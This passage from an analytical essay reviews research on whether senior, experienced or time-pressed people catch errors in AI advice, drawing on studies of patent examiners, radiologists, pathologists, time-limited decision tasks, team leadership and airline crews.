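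The closest evidence to a before-and-after test of promotion comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners judge inventors' applications rather than AI advice, but their choice is similar to that of an overseer who must find a reason to stop a recommendation. The law presumes that an application is valid, so examiners must grant the patent unless they can explain what is wrong with it.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners as they rose through the pay grades. After promotion, the same examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. With years of experience held constant, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points between grades 7 and 14.

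Because the study followed the same people, the result can't be due to lenient examiners staying in the job longer. It is also the opposite of what laboratory studies of power found, where people who felt powerful accepted less of what others told them. But promotion changed more than rank, since each step up cut the time allowed for an application by roughly 10–15%, and examiners at grade 14 no longer needed anyone to review their decisions.

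A higher grant rate doesn't prove that the examiners had become worse at spotting bad applications, because they might have lowered their standards. Frakes and Wasserman's *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* measures quality using drug patents that inventors had also applied for in Europe. It focuses on secondary patents, which cover something other than a drug's active ingredient. The European office was 7.3 percentage points less likely to have allowed the matching application for patents granted in the year after an examiner's promotion than for those granted in the year before.

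Promoted American examiners approved more patents that the European office rejected. Worse judgment could explain this, but so could lower standards, since the extra patents would mostly be doubtful ones. To measure how well the examiners told good applications from bad, researchers would also need to know what the European office did with the applications they refused.

Comparing grades gives some idea of whether time or authority mattered more. The table gives review time relative to grade 11, and its last column shows how much less often the European office allowed the matching secondary patents.

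| Grade | Review time allowed | Supervisor reviews decisions | European approval compared with grade 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | Yes | – |
| 12 | 90% | Yes | 4.9 points lower |
| 13 | 78% | Yes, but less after a further promotion within the grade | 6.5 points lower |
| 14 | 67% | No | 9.4 points lower |

About half of the decline had appeared by grade 12, when examiners had less time but supervisors still reviewed all their decisions. This suggests that having less time caused at least part of the decline. However, the estimates are imprecise, and only the one for grade 14 is clearly different from zero.

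In February 2010, the Patent Office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. Over the next two years, the European office became about 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to have allowed the matching secondary patents. This result is suggestive at best, because it covers only 520 patents and has no comparison group, but checking may have improved without any change in rank.

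Supervision probably matters as well. Patent Progress (2018) describes research by Blatt and Huang on the trial period that examiners must complete before they can sign decisions alone. During this period, reviewers check much of their work for errors, and examiners who make too many don't get the promotion or pay rise. Examiners generally granted more patents as they became more senior, but granted fewer during the trial period. A lower grant rate isn't necessarily more accurate, but examiners seem to have worked differently when reviewers were checking them, so some of the apparent effect of seniority may come from no longer being checked.

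## Whether experience protects senior overseers

The best argument for having senior people check AI advice is that they have usually done the work for longer. An overseer who has read thousands of loan files knows what a sound small business looks like on paper, and so should notice when the system recommends refusing one. A new analyst has little to compare the recommendation with except the system's own explanation. If experience helps enough, senior people could be the best checkers available even if power makes them overconfident.

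Most of the evidence comes from experiments on doctors, because researchers can show them a case with an agreed diagnosis and attach wrong AI advice to it. These experiments measure scrutiny more directly than the experiments on power did. They suggest that experience can help a great deal, but mainly experience with the task itself.

### Experience and rank

Suppose the head of lending spent eight years as an analyst, reading about 30 files a week, and became head ten years ago. The head now signs off 200 decisions a week but reads only three of the files closely. The bank bought its screening system three years ago, so the head has never prepared a file with it. A junior analyst who joined that year has used the system every day and has learned that it sometimes records early repayments as missed ones.

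The head has 18 years of experience and the analyst has three, but the analyst may have more of the experience that helps in spotting this system's mistakes. Promotion gave the head more authority over loans but left them with less practice at reading files. The head may still catch errors the analyst would miss, because they know things the analyst doesn't, such as how local builders coped with the last recession.

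Skills may fade even in people who keep doing the job. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After the doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI was responsible, overseers could lose some of their skill by using the system they are supposed to check.

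### How much experience can help

The clearest benefit appeared in people with experience but little rank. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 written breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents, who were still training as specialists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the researchers had made half of the estimates wrong.

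Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. The advanced residents distrusted the AI mainly when it was wrong. Their median confidence in its estimates was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents.

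Radiologists reading real brain scans showed a similar pattern. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated those spots as certainly clear 63.3% of the time without the AI, but only 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time both with and without the AI.

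The study had only three readers at each level, so one unusually cautious reader could have changed the result. The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI when it was right. They found all the real aneurysms with its help and only 69% without it. They seem to have accepted most of what the AI marked.

In an older and larger experiment, experience gave only partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Sánchez notes that the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. The last column estimates scrutiny by assuming that radiologists accepted the AI's rating whenever both were correct or both were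 wrong.

| Readers | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Estimated gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

By this estimate, the inexperienced readers accepted right and wrong advice equally often, like Archer in the earlier example. The true gaps between acceptance of right and wrong advice are probably somewhat larger, because readers would have made some of the mistakes without the AI. The very experienced readers rejected far more wrong advice and were no less accurate when the advice was right, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical. They still gave the wrong rating in more than half the cases where the AI was wrong.

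The inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. More confidence might have made them reject more of the AI's advice, but it wouldn't have made them better at reading mammograms. So confidence that comes from power can't substitute for confidence based on skill, though they may look the same to a colleague.

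Experienced doctors can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected its correct answers, or they may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

### Years of service and knowledge of the task

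*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label didn't detectably change their accuracy.

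| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Right diagnosis both times | 28.26% | 17.32% |

These figures imply that radiologists gave the right diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%. Radiologists were also more accurate when the advice was right, but both groups did roughly 40 percentage points worse when it was wrong.

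More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but neither years of experience nor anything else the researchers measured predicted who would misjudge both cases in which the advice was wrong. Two cases may be too few to show which radiologists are more prone to following wrong advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting each wrong suggestion, about a quarter would fail twice and a quarter would succeed twice, which is close to what happened.

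A more recent study of skin disease has received attention for finding that experience protects doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. It says physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The data in an earlier version of the research paper show a less clear pattern.

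In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students to diagnose 12 photographs each. The AI's suggestions were right about 79% of the time. Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but without the AI their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy had little room to fall, so this result is weak evidence that they resisted wrong advice.

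The comparison with students is more useful because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

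This measure partly reflects diagnostic skill, though. A physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would miss two in a row 78% of the time without looking at the AI's advice. Anyone who missed two in a row on the wrong-advice cases could count as deferential.

Deference didn't fall steadily with years of experience. Doctors with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. For doctors with more than 20 years, the difference was only 3 points, and the plausible range ran from 27 points less likely to 21 points more likely. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the longest-serving doctors, the group most like senior overseers.

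The order of events may also matter. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis already in mind. An overseer in an ordinary approval has not yet formed a judgment to check it against. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. The largest increase in the earlier paper was 19 points, among physicians who also saw a language model's written explanation, but the differences for physicians weren't statistically significant. But the very experienced radiologists studied by Kim and colleagues looked at the AI's marks first and weren't swayed by them.

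### Doctors outside their own practice

Doctors can still be misled by incorrect AI advice after training in how to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

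The second average includes three cases with good advice. If those physicians did as well on them as the control group did, they scored only about 62% on the other three cases. But every participant was a physician with the same training, so the trial can't show whether less experienced or untrained people would have done worse.

Experience seems to help least when the case is new to everybody. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total, who averaged 13.1 years of experience in the first and 10.6 in the second. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

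The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, although the correct answer for both was 50.

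Following the AI may have made its labels look right. At those treatment rates, a typical physician would have seen about 19 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, but only 12 of the others, because fewer of them received it. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery rates instead of counting successes.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users in an earlier study. They didn't compare the two groups directly, but there is no sign that medical experience helped.

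The experiments used an invented disease so that prior knowledge couldn't affect the results. They are therefore a poor guide to how doctors handle familiar illnesses, but a reasonable warning about unfamiliar ones. The physicians also had no patient histories and weren't told whether the AI had been tested. A head of lending who built a career on farm loans may be in a similar position when an AI system assesses a software company.

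### When experience is likely to help

The results are more consistent once the type of experience and the AI's error rate are considered. The table shows how much worse people did when the advice was wrong. For the brain scans, it shows the fall in the share of falsely marked spots that readers rated as certainly clear.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Drop among less experienced people | Drop among more experienced people |
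|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of the cases | 32 points | 1 point |
| Kim and colleagues | False marks in half of the scans | 40 points | 0 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 cases | 60 points | 37 points |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | 38 points | 40 points |

Experienced people did best where the AI was wrong most often. Experts who keep seeing mistakes have good reason to check every suggestion, but they may stop checking after a long run of right answers. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and the two studies with the best results for experts had only 20 and 9 participants. But organisations would rarely adopt a system that was wrong a quarter of the time, so even the less encouraging results may overstate how alert experts will be in practice.

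A reliable system also gives a senior overseer few chances to learn what its mistakes look like. If 1% of the bank's recommendations are wrong, the head of lending approves about two wrong ones a week. But if the three files the head reads closely each week are chosen at random, they will include a wrong recommendation only about once every eight months.

Experience teaches people more when they find out whether they were right. A radiologist who suspects cancer may later see the biopsy result, but a head of lending never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The same lack of feedback may help explain why experience didn't distinguish the better bail judges from the others in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

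None of these medical studies varied power. The very experienced radiologists probably had more authority at work than the trainees, and they still checked better. If power harmed their scrutiny, the harm was too small to cancel the benefit of experience in those tasks. But these radiologists were judging scans for a study, with little to remind them of their rank. Fast and colleagues linked power at work to overconfidence only after people were reminded of their rank.

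No study has directly tested the premise that experience fails to make up for the effects of power. Researchers could do so by giving the same scans, with the same mix of right and wrong AI advice, to three groups: department heads who still read scans every week, heads who have mostly stopped, and staff radiologists with as much recent practice as the first group. A difference between the two groups of heads would suggest that practice matters. A difference between the practising heads and the staff would suggest an effect of rank, or of whatever got the heads promoted.

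## Time pressure and the checking of AI advice

Experience helps overseers only if they have time to use it. The argument against the senior checker depends on the assumption that time pressure makes checking worse, but a short deadline could make people rely on AI either more or less. An overseer in a hurry may accept a recommendation unchecked because checking takes time. The overseer may instead ignore it and go with a first impression, because reading it also takes time, especially if it comes with a long explanation.

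Suppose the head of lending has one minute to decide on the builder's loan. The head might accept the system's refusal because nothing in the summary looks odd, or skip the summary and grant the loan because the owner has always seemed reliable. The head checks nothing in either case, but accepting the refusal raises the head's rate of agreement with the system, while granting the loan lowers it.

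### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. All but three were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Errors matter because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

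Everyone first made the estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many mistakes in the rest.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
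| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgments replaced by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | .48 | .54 |

On average, these experts did better with the AI in a hurry than alone with no time limit, although they had seen the images once before. A department short of time may therefore benefit from AI even if haste makes people check its advice less.

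To count replaced judgments, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an expert's wrong answer. The 7% understates how easily the AI could mislead people, because the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right. But some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the AI. An expert who says 27% one day may say 23% two weeks later, and no group made both sets of estimates without AI.

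The countdown didn't make these reversals more common. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made them more serious, because the average error was larger. But there were only 19 cases on each side of that comparison and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that haste pulled estimates towards the AI is stronger (p = .017). The researchers measured the pull with a variant of the weight on advice:

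reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This measure always falls between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. Someone who moves from 40 down to 30 when the AI's estimate is 60 scores .25, despite moving away from the advice. The researchers also ran a regression that accounts for direction, with similar results. The AI's estimate had a weight of .41 without the countdown and .48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from .57 to .50. The AI's estimate influenced experts even when it was worse than their own, though less strongly, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

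Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. Reliance was .06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Rosbach and colleagues warn that more experienced experts could be ignoring good advice as well as bad.

Experts who were one point more confident on a five-point scale when working alone relied on the AI .03 less, while those one point more confident when working with it relied on it .08 more. The confidence that See and colleagues found in people who felt powerful was confidence in their own first estimates, so it corresponds to the .03 decrease. In this task, the countdown changed reliance about twice as much as one point of that confidence did. Confidence when working with the AI may result from reliance rather than cause it, since people probably feel surer when they agree with the AI.

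Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more but felt just as sure of their answers, so they had little warning that anything had changed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which examines confirmation bias in the same task, reports an average confidence with AI of 3.65 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

A ten-second countdown is more like an emergency, such as an engine failure in flight, than an ordinary day of approvals. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of cases waiting, not by a time limit on each one.

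### Why the experiments disagree

In an older experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), participants used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone mission. Here too, those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

Time pressure can improve results because people with plenty of time often second-guess a good aid. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people used an aid in a detection task with no time pressure. They fell furthest short of the best possible use of the aid when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A deadline that discouraged second-guessing would improve their results without making them better at checking.

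Rieger and Manzey note in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* that time pressure usually makes people worse at visual searches when they work alone, but that an automated aid might offset this. This could happen if people relied on the aid more when they were in a hurry. However, Rosbach and colleagues cite research by the same pair as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short.

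Differences between tasks could produce both results. Ignoring the aid saves time when a person can see the answer at a glance, but accepting its answer saves time when finding one takes a long search. The timing of the advice also seems to matter. In luggage-screening experiments that allowed either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray, the shorter limit hurt people's performance when they saw the aid's advice first, but not when they inspected the bag first.

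*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the order directly. Online participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

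In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without visible timers. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 56% with the timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the small difference may be that people who had worked with the timers kept the same pace after the timers disappeared. An overseer who gets a quiet week after a busy month might likewise keep skimming.

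The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. When the advice came first, the timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% and cut the time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. When people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, over-reliance rose from 36% to 44%, though this increase is much less certain. The timers lowered accuracy from 66% to 51% without AI, but only from 77% to 74% when the advice came first, probably because people in a hurry also accepted more of the AI's good recommendations.

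*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of rushing the first answer depended on the task.

These results make more sense if haste keeps people close to whatever answer they already have. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats an AI's recommendation as an anchor, a starting point that people need time and effort to move away from. Rosbach and colleagues report that in its experiments on predicting students' performance, people with less time moved away from the AI's answer less. Haste should therefore keep people closer to the AI's answer if they see it first, and closer to their own if they answer first. The small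 rise in over-reliance among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first doesn't quite fit this, but their first answers were also rushed, so they may have had good reason to doubt them.

In an ordinary approval, the overseer sees the recommendation first, so on this account a hurried overseer will usually accept too much. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* partly supports this with an experiment on a similar decision. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and they used the advice less accurately when they had 12. They used it more accurately when the system was more transparent, so the extra information seems to have been worth the time it took to read.

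Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people followed right and wrong advice from a chatbot. They gave 485 people reasoning problems that tempt most readers towards a wrong answer. Participants could consult the chatbot, which gave either the right answer or the tempting one, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem.

| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
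|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gap | 5.7 points | −4.9 points |

At face value, the time limit removed what little scrutiny there was by making people reject more good advice, rather than accept more bad advice. But the change in the gap between how often they followed good and bad advice could be chance (p = .10). Even people with unlimited time followed three-quarters of the wrong answers, so a lack of time can't have been their main problem.

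Motivation and feedback made a much clearer difference. In another experiment with 450 people and no time limit, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also followed slightly more of the right advice. The difference between how often they followed right and wrong advice was about 35 percentage points, compared with 8 for the others. Most overseers aren't rewarded for each error they catch or told immediately whether they were right.

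### Forty files in an hour

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) varied time pressure by changing how quickly customers arrived in a laboratory experiment where participants could follow or ignore an algorithm's advice. Participants were more willing to follow the advice when customers arrived faster. Those with the better algorithm and the busier queue followed it increasingly often as the session went on.

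Programmers also seem to check less when they have less time for a whole project. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Those with one hour used the AI's output almost unchanged in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They also rejected its output less often. The researchers were trying to validate a new measure of reliance, and chose the time limits because they expected time pressure to increase reliance. They didn't compare how the developers treated good and bad output, so the higher rate of reuse doesn't prove that developers with one hour checked less carefully.

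Lack of time alone can explain some failures to check AI advice, without any psychological cause. Suppose the head of lending has one hour to approve 40 AI recommendations, and a real check, which means comparing the system's summary with the credit record, takes six minutes. Anyone in that position could check only ten files and would have to leave the other 30 unchecked.

If four of the 40 recommendations are wrong and the head picks ten files at random, those ten will contain one wrong recommendation on average. The table compares a perfect checker with one who misses 40% of the errors in the files they check.

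| Checker | Time available | Files checked | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 1 hour | 10 | 1.0 of 4 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 1 hour | 10 | 0.6 of 4 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 4 hours | 40 | 2.4 of 4 |

The mediocre checker with enough time catches more than twice as many errors as the perfect checker with too little time. Cutting the number of files would help this bank more than replacing an overconfident head with a humble one.

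The head could do better by choosing which files to check. If the ten most doubtful files contained half of the errors, a perfect checker would catch two errors in the hour. But the head would need some way to recognise doubtful files, and a system that is confidently wrong about a repayment won't flag the mistake. Spending 90 seconds on every file would catch errors visible in the summary, such as a loan amount with an extra zero, but not the early repayment that the system counted as a missed one.

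### Rank or workload

If senior people have less time for each decision, that alone may make them worse at checking AI advice, even if power has no effect on the mind. Suppose everyone at a bank catches 60% of errors when they have six minutes for a file and 20% when they have 90 seconds. Managers have only 90 seconds for 80% of their files, and analysts for 20% of theirs. Managers will then catch 28% of errors and analysts 52%. An auditor would find a gap of 24 percentage points between the ranks, although a manager and an analyst given the same time would do equally well.

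Something like this may have happened at the US Patent Office, where promotion also cut the time examiners had for each application. How common the pattern is elsewhere depends on the job. A head of department may have hundreds of requests to approve each week, while a senior court judge may have far more time per case than a judge who decides bail.

Power and haste could also make each other's effects worse. A head who already has a firm opinion of the builder may override the system faster when busy, because confidence and lack of time both discourage checking the advice again. If the builder is unfamiliar, the same head has no opinion to defend and may accept the recommendation without reading it. Haste would then increase both mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances.

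None of the experiments on time pressure described here varied participants' power, so they can't show whether power and haste compound each other. The experiment proposed earlier, in which some people get real control over a partner's pay, could test this if half of each group also had a short deadline. If the effects do compound, the deadline should reduce scrutiny more among the people with power.

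Researchers would have to be careful about fixing the time spent on each file, though, because power may affect checking partly by making people feel they need less of it. A confident manager might close a file after one minute when six were available, and an experiment that made everyone spend the same time would hide that effect. Comparing managers and analysts who happened to spend equally long would hide it too. The head of lending who overruled the system in under a minute had no queue waiting, so a lighter workload would not have led to a longer look at the builder's repayments.

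## When the senior person decides in front of subordinates

An overseer with plenty of time can still miss a mistake that someone else in the room has noticed. If the junior analyst at the bank doesn't mention the miscounted repayment, the head of lending has to find it alone.

### How a doubt goes unspoken

Suppose the head, instead of overruling the system, opens the meeting by agreeing with the refusal and talks for several minutes about how risky builders are this year. The analyst could have mentioned the repayment as a plain fact before the head spoke, but now she would be contradicting both the software and the person who writes her appraisal. She may also assume that the head has seen the repayment history and decided it doesn't matter. The second analyst notices that she isn't objecting and drops his own, vaguer doubt. The head hears no objections, takes this for agreement and signs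 with more confidence.

The less often the analysts report the errors they notice, the less their silence should reassure the head. Suppose that 20% of the system's recommendations are wrong, that each of the two analysts independently notices 40% of the errors, and that neither raises false alarms. If they always report what they notice, their silence lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 8%. If they report only a quarter of what they notice, it lowers the chance only to 17%. A head who doesn't realise that the analysts are holding back will think the risk is about half what it is.

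In this example, the head may still be fully able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, but has less information to judge them by. A test that gave each overseer the same files to review alone therefore wouldn't detect the problem.

### Teams whose leaders felt powerful

In a 2013 paper on teams, Tost and colleagues proposed that people who feel powerful voice their own opinions more and value other people's less, so they dominate discussions. Their teammates conclude that the leader doesn't want to hear from them and share less of what they know, and the team does worse. The researchers expected this only when the leader held an official position, because people are more likely to interrupt an equal than a boss.

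In the first of three experiments, 106 students formed 20 teams and planned a simulated climb of Mount Everest, with each member receiving different information. The day before, some leaders wrote about a time they had power over someone. In the second, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Everyone had the same 45 clues, but each member also had two or three that nobody else had, so a team was unlikely to identify the murderer without sharing them. One member of each team wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries, and in half the teams that person also wore a name tag labeled "LEADER".

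In the third experiment, 38 teams of four chose a finance chief from three candidates. The best candidate looked bad unless the members pooled what they knew. Every team had an official leader, and some leaders read a reminder that each member had something unique to contribute.

| Experiment | Share of talking, powerful vs neutral | Team result, powerful vs neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Everest climb | 33% vs 19% | 59% vs 76% of goals reached |
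| Murder mystery, with leader's name tag | 42% vs 33% | 25% vs 75% of teams correct |
| Murder mystery, no name tag | 36% vs 34% | 62% vs 55% of teams correct |
| Finance chief, no reminder | 35% vs 24% | 0% vs 56% of teams correct |
| Finance chief, with reminder | 28% vs 26% | 60% vs 50% of teams correct |

The murder mystery experiment is the most useful of these because it separated having the title of leader from feeling powerful. Teams did well when the leader had written about groceries, and reasonably well when someone without the title had written about power. They did badly only when the leader had written about power. Members of those teams learned about 4.2 of the eight unshared clues, compared with 5.4 in teams whose leader had written about groceries. Rank may therefore do little harm to a discussion if the person who holds it doesn't feel especially powerful.

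But the name tag gave its wearer no control over anyone's pay or career. The head of lending has that control, and the analysts know it, so they may hold back even when the head doesn't feel powerful.

These are large effects from small numbers of teams. In the murder mystery, three of 12 teams with a powerful official leader found the answer, compared with nine of 12 with a neutral one. If the split had been four and eight instead, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The evidence that the title mattered was only just significant (p = .048), and the evidence that the reminder helped was weaker (p = .08). Like the advice experiments, these studies need independent replication, partly because of the questions about Gino's other data.

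The researchers also relied on teammates' estimates of who had talked most. In the Everest exercise, students gave their estimates after the climb, so members of teams that did badly may have blamed the leader for talking too much. The leaders in that experiment had also written about how their past experience of power could help them in the exercise, and some may have taken this as a hint to take charge.

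None of the leaders knew more about the task than their teammates. Tost and colleagues suggest that a dominant leader may do less harm when far more expert than the team, or in a crisis that leaves no time for discussion. The first exception might apply to a head of lending who knows the building trade far better than the analysts. But that knowledge wouldn't help with the repayment, which only the analyst has noticed.

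### First officers and their captains

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. A captain outranks the first officer, but the two usually take turns flying, and whoever isn't flying is supposed to watch for mistakes and point them out. So on about half of all flights, the first officer has to check a superior's work.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the Board held the crew at least partly responsible. The captain was flying the plane in 30 of them (81%).

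The captain might have been flying more often than usual for ordinary reasons. Captains normally steer the plane on the ground, and they may take the controls in bad weather or when something goes wrong. The Board set aside the 22 accidents in which these reasons could have affected who was flying, and the captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be at the controls, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of the 15 by chance only about four times in a thousand.

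Even so, the Board drew no conclusion from the captains' share. One alternative explanation is that flying takes up attention a captain needs to make decisions. The Board cites a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying the plane. Flights with the captain at the controls might therefore be riskier even if the first officer feels free to object.

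The errors are better evidence of whether first officers were deferring. The Board identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to notice or challenge somebody else's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70. The Board had named 53 of the 70 unchallenged mistakes as causes of the accidents.

Crews failed to challenge at least 28 of the 51 bad tactical decisions, such as continuing with an unstable landing approach, but only 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. First officers' reluctance to question a captain's judgment could explain the difference, because a skipped checklist is plainly a mistake, while whether to land is the captain's decision.

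But bad decisions are also harder to recognise. Of the 28 that nobody challenged, 20 were failures to do something, so there may have been no obvious moment to object. The Board couldn't tell from its records whether a silent pilot had missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet. It also didn't count unchallenged errors on flights that landed safely, so the 31 accidents don't show how much silence raises the risk of an accident.

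In 11 of the 15 accidents with the relevant records, the captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together. At two airlines that supplied figures for comparison, the Board estimated that about 7% and 30% of crews on a given day were on their first day together. A first officer may find it harder to challenge a captain they have just met, but two strangers may also coordinate badly for reasons unrelated to rank.

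### Whether a second person catches the machine's errors

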